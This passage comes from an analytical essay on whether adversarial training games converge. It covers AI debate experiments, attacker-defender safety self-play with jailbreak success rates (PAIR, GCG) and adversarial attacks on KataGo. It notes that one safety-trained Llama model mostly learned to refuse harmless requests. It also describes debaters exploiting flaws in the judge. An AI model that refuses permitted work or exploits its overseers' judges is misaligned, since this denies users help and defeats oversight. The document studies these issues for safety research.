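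By contrast, the DeepMind researchers found in preliminary experiments that training against a frozen critic worked no better than training with none, and they concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Both results could be right. The best of ten solutions is still something the original model was fairly likely to write, so an ordinary critic can handle it. Over a long training run, though, Alice may find arguments that a frozen critic can't learn to answer.

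Arcadia Alignment's method provides little evidence about convergence, because it directly computes the maximum over solutions of the minimum over critiques and so has no learning path that could cycle. It also misses rare strategies, which reinforcement learning could make common after a few successes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't detect tricks that work on a judge across many questions, which is the kind Alice learned at DeepMind.

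### A prover-estimator run that did not learn

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate. The models seem to have learned almost nothing, but Guan and Hou concluded that the incentives of debate don't match what gradient learning can find. That conclusion would be the most direct evidence against convergence if it were right.

The experiments started with Llama 3.2 models of 1 billion parameters and later used models of 3 billion and 8 billion. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer to a question from QuALITY was correct. A stronger model acted as an oracle and decided whether the final subclaim was true. The two players, a prover and an estimator, had separate weights. Both were trained using GRPO with a penalty for diverging from the base model, but the estimator was updated at every iteration and the prover only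 at every fifth. The 1B run lasted at most 100 iterations, so the prover was updated at most 20 times.

The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the base model was almost flat. Guan and Hou acknowledge that an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3B run, the estimator gave probabilities close to one half at every level, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

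None of this looks like cycling. A cycling prover would move away from the base model and perhaps return, so its KL divergence would rise and fall. There is also little sign that the players were drawn to a spurious attractor, because the prover barely moved from the base model.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents "collapse into non-informative equilibria", which is also doubtful. Under the protocol's payoffs, a prover that knows whether a subclaim is true earns 0.5 against an estimate of one half by correctly saying whether the estimate is too high or too low, so an estimator that always answers one half is easy to exploit. The pair would be at an equilibrium only if the prover couldn't tell true subclaims from false ones, which may well be the case for a model with 1 billion parameters reading a long story. The abstract also mentions an analysis of the models' internal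 representations, but the results section contains none.

More basically, this run couldn't test whether the game's incentives make the estimator accurate. In the protocol, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the theorem has to show that this rewards accuracy. Guan and Hou instead treated the estimator as a trusted player and trained it by supervised learning to minimize its squared error against the oracle's labels. The estimator still failed to improve, even though its opponent was barely changing. Neither a moving opponent nor a conflict between the two players' gradients can explain that failure.

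Guan and Hou say that the failures are structural rather than effects of scale or implementation. This is hard to accept given the limitations they list, which include small models, limited computing power, shallow debates, no direct test of obfuscated arguments, and no supervision of how the prover split up claims. They also report noisy rewards that were only weakly correlated with correctness. Any of these could stop learning even in a game with good incentives.

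Their proposed next steps are sensible. They would first check that the oracle is reliable, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then let both players learn. If capable players clearly improved and then drifted away from honest play, that would support their claim. For now, the theorems about cycles and spurious attractors are much better evidence for the mismatch between incentives and learning than this experiment is.

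### Attackers and defenders

Researchers have run more adversarial training on a related problem, in which an attacker writes prompts to draw harmful responses from a defender. Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, described a zero-sum version where one model plays both roles. The defender loses if it gives a harmful response or refuses a harmless request. Jaques reported up to 95% fewer harmful outputs on some benchmarks, with 5% more refusals. An attacker trained alone repeated a few attacks, while self-play produced a wider range.

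Jaques also claimed a theoretical guarantee that the defender is safe against any prompt "if the game converges to the Nash". Like the argument for debate, this guarantee assumes convergence without establishing it. The benchmark results are encouraging, but they don't show that the game converges.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reject both the zero-sum reward and the shared weights in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Their attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender responds without seeing the original. The defender should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good way to deflect a request. They instead reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful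 request or deflects a harmless one. Bob's long critiques in the DeepMind run were similarly an easy way to win that didn't serve the game's purpose.

The researchers compared three update rules in their method, AdvGame. Two of them, DPO-MD and IPO-MD, use preferences between pairs of responses and draw training samples from a moving average of each model's recent weights. DPO-MD is based on DPO, and IPO-MD replaces the DPO loss with a squared error. GRPO instead uses numerical scores from a judge. In training runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the two preference methods had similar, fairly smooth reward curves. With GRPO, the curves fluctuated widely and the defender's reward was lower.

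The table shows results for all three rules and for Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum method that Jaques described. PAIR is an automated attack that searches for new prompts against the finished model.

| Model and training | Harmful responses to fixed attacks | Success rate of PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 69.6% | 45.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 37.2% | 98.4% |
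| Qwen, DPO-MD | 8.5% | 7.2% | 94.4% |
| Qwen, IPO-MD | 7.8% | 8.4% | 91.6% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 22.3% | 15.0% | 93.6% |
| Llama, original | 58.6% | 42.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 23.7% | 72.8% |
| Llama, DPO-MD | 6.4% | 9.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama, IPO-MD | 6.3% | 10.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama, GRPO | 1.5% | 7.6% | 45.6% |

In Paulus and colleagues' results, the preference methods were safer than GRPO for Qwen but not for Llama, where GRPO gave the fewest harmful responses in the table. This contradicts their claim that the preference methods were consistently safer. The Llama model trained with GRPO also answered fewer than half of the harmless requests, so it seems to have learned mainly to refuse.

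The comparison doesn't isolate the update rule, because the preference methods also use a different kind of judge. When the researchers changed one thing at a time in DPO-MD, switching to a judge that gave numerical scores worsened both safety and general ability, and sampling from the current weights instead of the moving average worsened safety. They don't claim that GRPO always performs badly, and they say better settings or rewards might help.

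Paulus and colleagues suggest that the moving average smooths out the updates and stops the models from overfitting to recent changes. This seems more likely than the idea that it stops the players from circling, because in the game $xy$ it would make them spiral outwards, as momentum does. We can't tell from the reward curves alone whether GRPO's fluctuations were a cycle or noise. Matching attackers from one stage of training with defenders from another would help to settle this.

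Cycling should be less likely in their game because the defender reads the prompt before responding. Its best response to a given prompt therefore doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. Both players also incur a KL penalty for leaving a reference model, which gives the defender exactly one best response to every prompt. Given those responses, the attacker also has exactly one best strategy, so the game has a single equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to a two-turn debate with KL penalties, because Bob reads Alice's answer before he criticises it. But this reasoning assumes that the players can choose a separate response for every prompt. A network shares its weights between prompts, and it isn't trained on prompts that its opponent has stopped sending.

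The PAIR results are better evidence of distance from equilibrium than the training curves, because PAIR searches for new weaknesses in the defender after training. It succeeded against the Qwen version of Self-RedTeam 37.2% of the time. If a defender at equilibrium would be safe against every prompt, this one was far from equilibrium. Another attack, GCG, which can use unreadable strings, succeeded 25.3% of the time against Qwen trained with DPO-MD. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left unreadable attacks out of their game, so GCG's success reflects a limit of the game they chose and possibly also a failure to solve it.

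### Why strong play in Go and StarCraft is not enough

In its 2018 announcement, OpenAI compared training debaters to the self-play that produced the Go program AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's own agents for the video game Dota 2. Later work on Go showed that strong players trained this way can still be far from an equilibrium.

DeepMind treated cycling as a practical problem when it trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which one army can beat a second and lose to a third. Plain self-play could cycle through strategies indefinitely. In 2019, Vinyals and colleagues described a league of agents designed to prevent this. The main agents trained against themselves and past versions of all the league's agents. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level and ranked above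 99.8% of active human players. The league needed twelve agents training at once for 44 days, which would be expensive with large language models. AlphaStar's success against people also didn't rule out a strategy that could beat it but that neither the exploiters nor human players had found.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of it, and the adversary eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by drawing KataGo into positions where the adversary could surround a large ring of KataGo's stones, a threat that KataGo did not detect until it was too late. The adversary otherwise played poorly enough for human amateurs to beat it. So KataGo beats people, people beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors.

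That result gives a lower bound on the duality gap. We count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and treat Go as symmetric between the players, so both sides earn zero on average when KataGo plays itself. If either side switched to the adversary's strategy, it would win at least 97% of its games and earn at least 0.94 on average. The two possible gains add up to a duality gap of at least 1.88 out of a maximum of 2, so by this measure one of the strongest Go programs in the world was almost as far from equilibrium as possible.

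A rating hides this weakness because it averages over the opponents a program meets. If KataGo played 10,000 ordinary opponents and one adversary, losing every game to the adversary would lower its average win rate by about 0.01 percentage points. The duality gap depends only on the opponent that does best against the program. Self-play also did little to correct the weakness, because sensible players rarely create the positions the adversary aims for. Similarly, two honest debaters who train against each other get no practice rebutting lies that neither of them tells.

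KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the other used a different network architecture. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones, so even repeated training against one kind of exploit hadn't removed it.

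Debate may be harder to secure than Go because an adversary can win by exploiting flaws in the judge as well as flaws in its opponent's play. Go doesn't need a judge because its rules determine the winner exactly.
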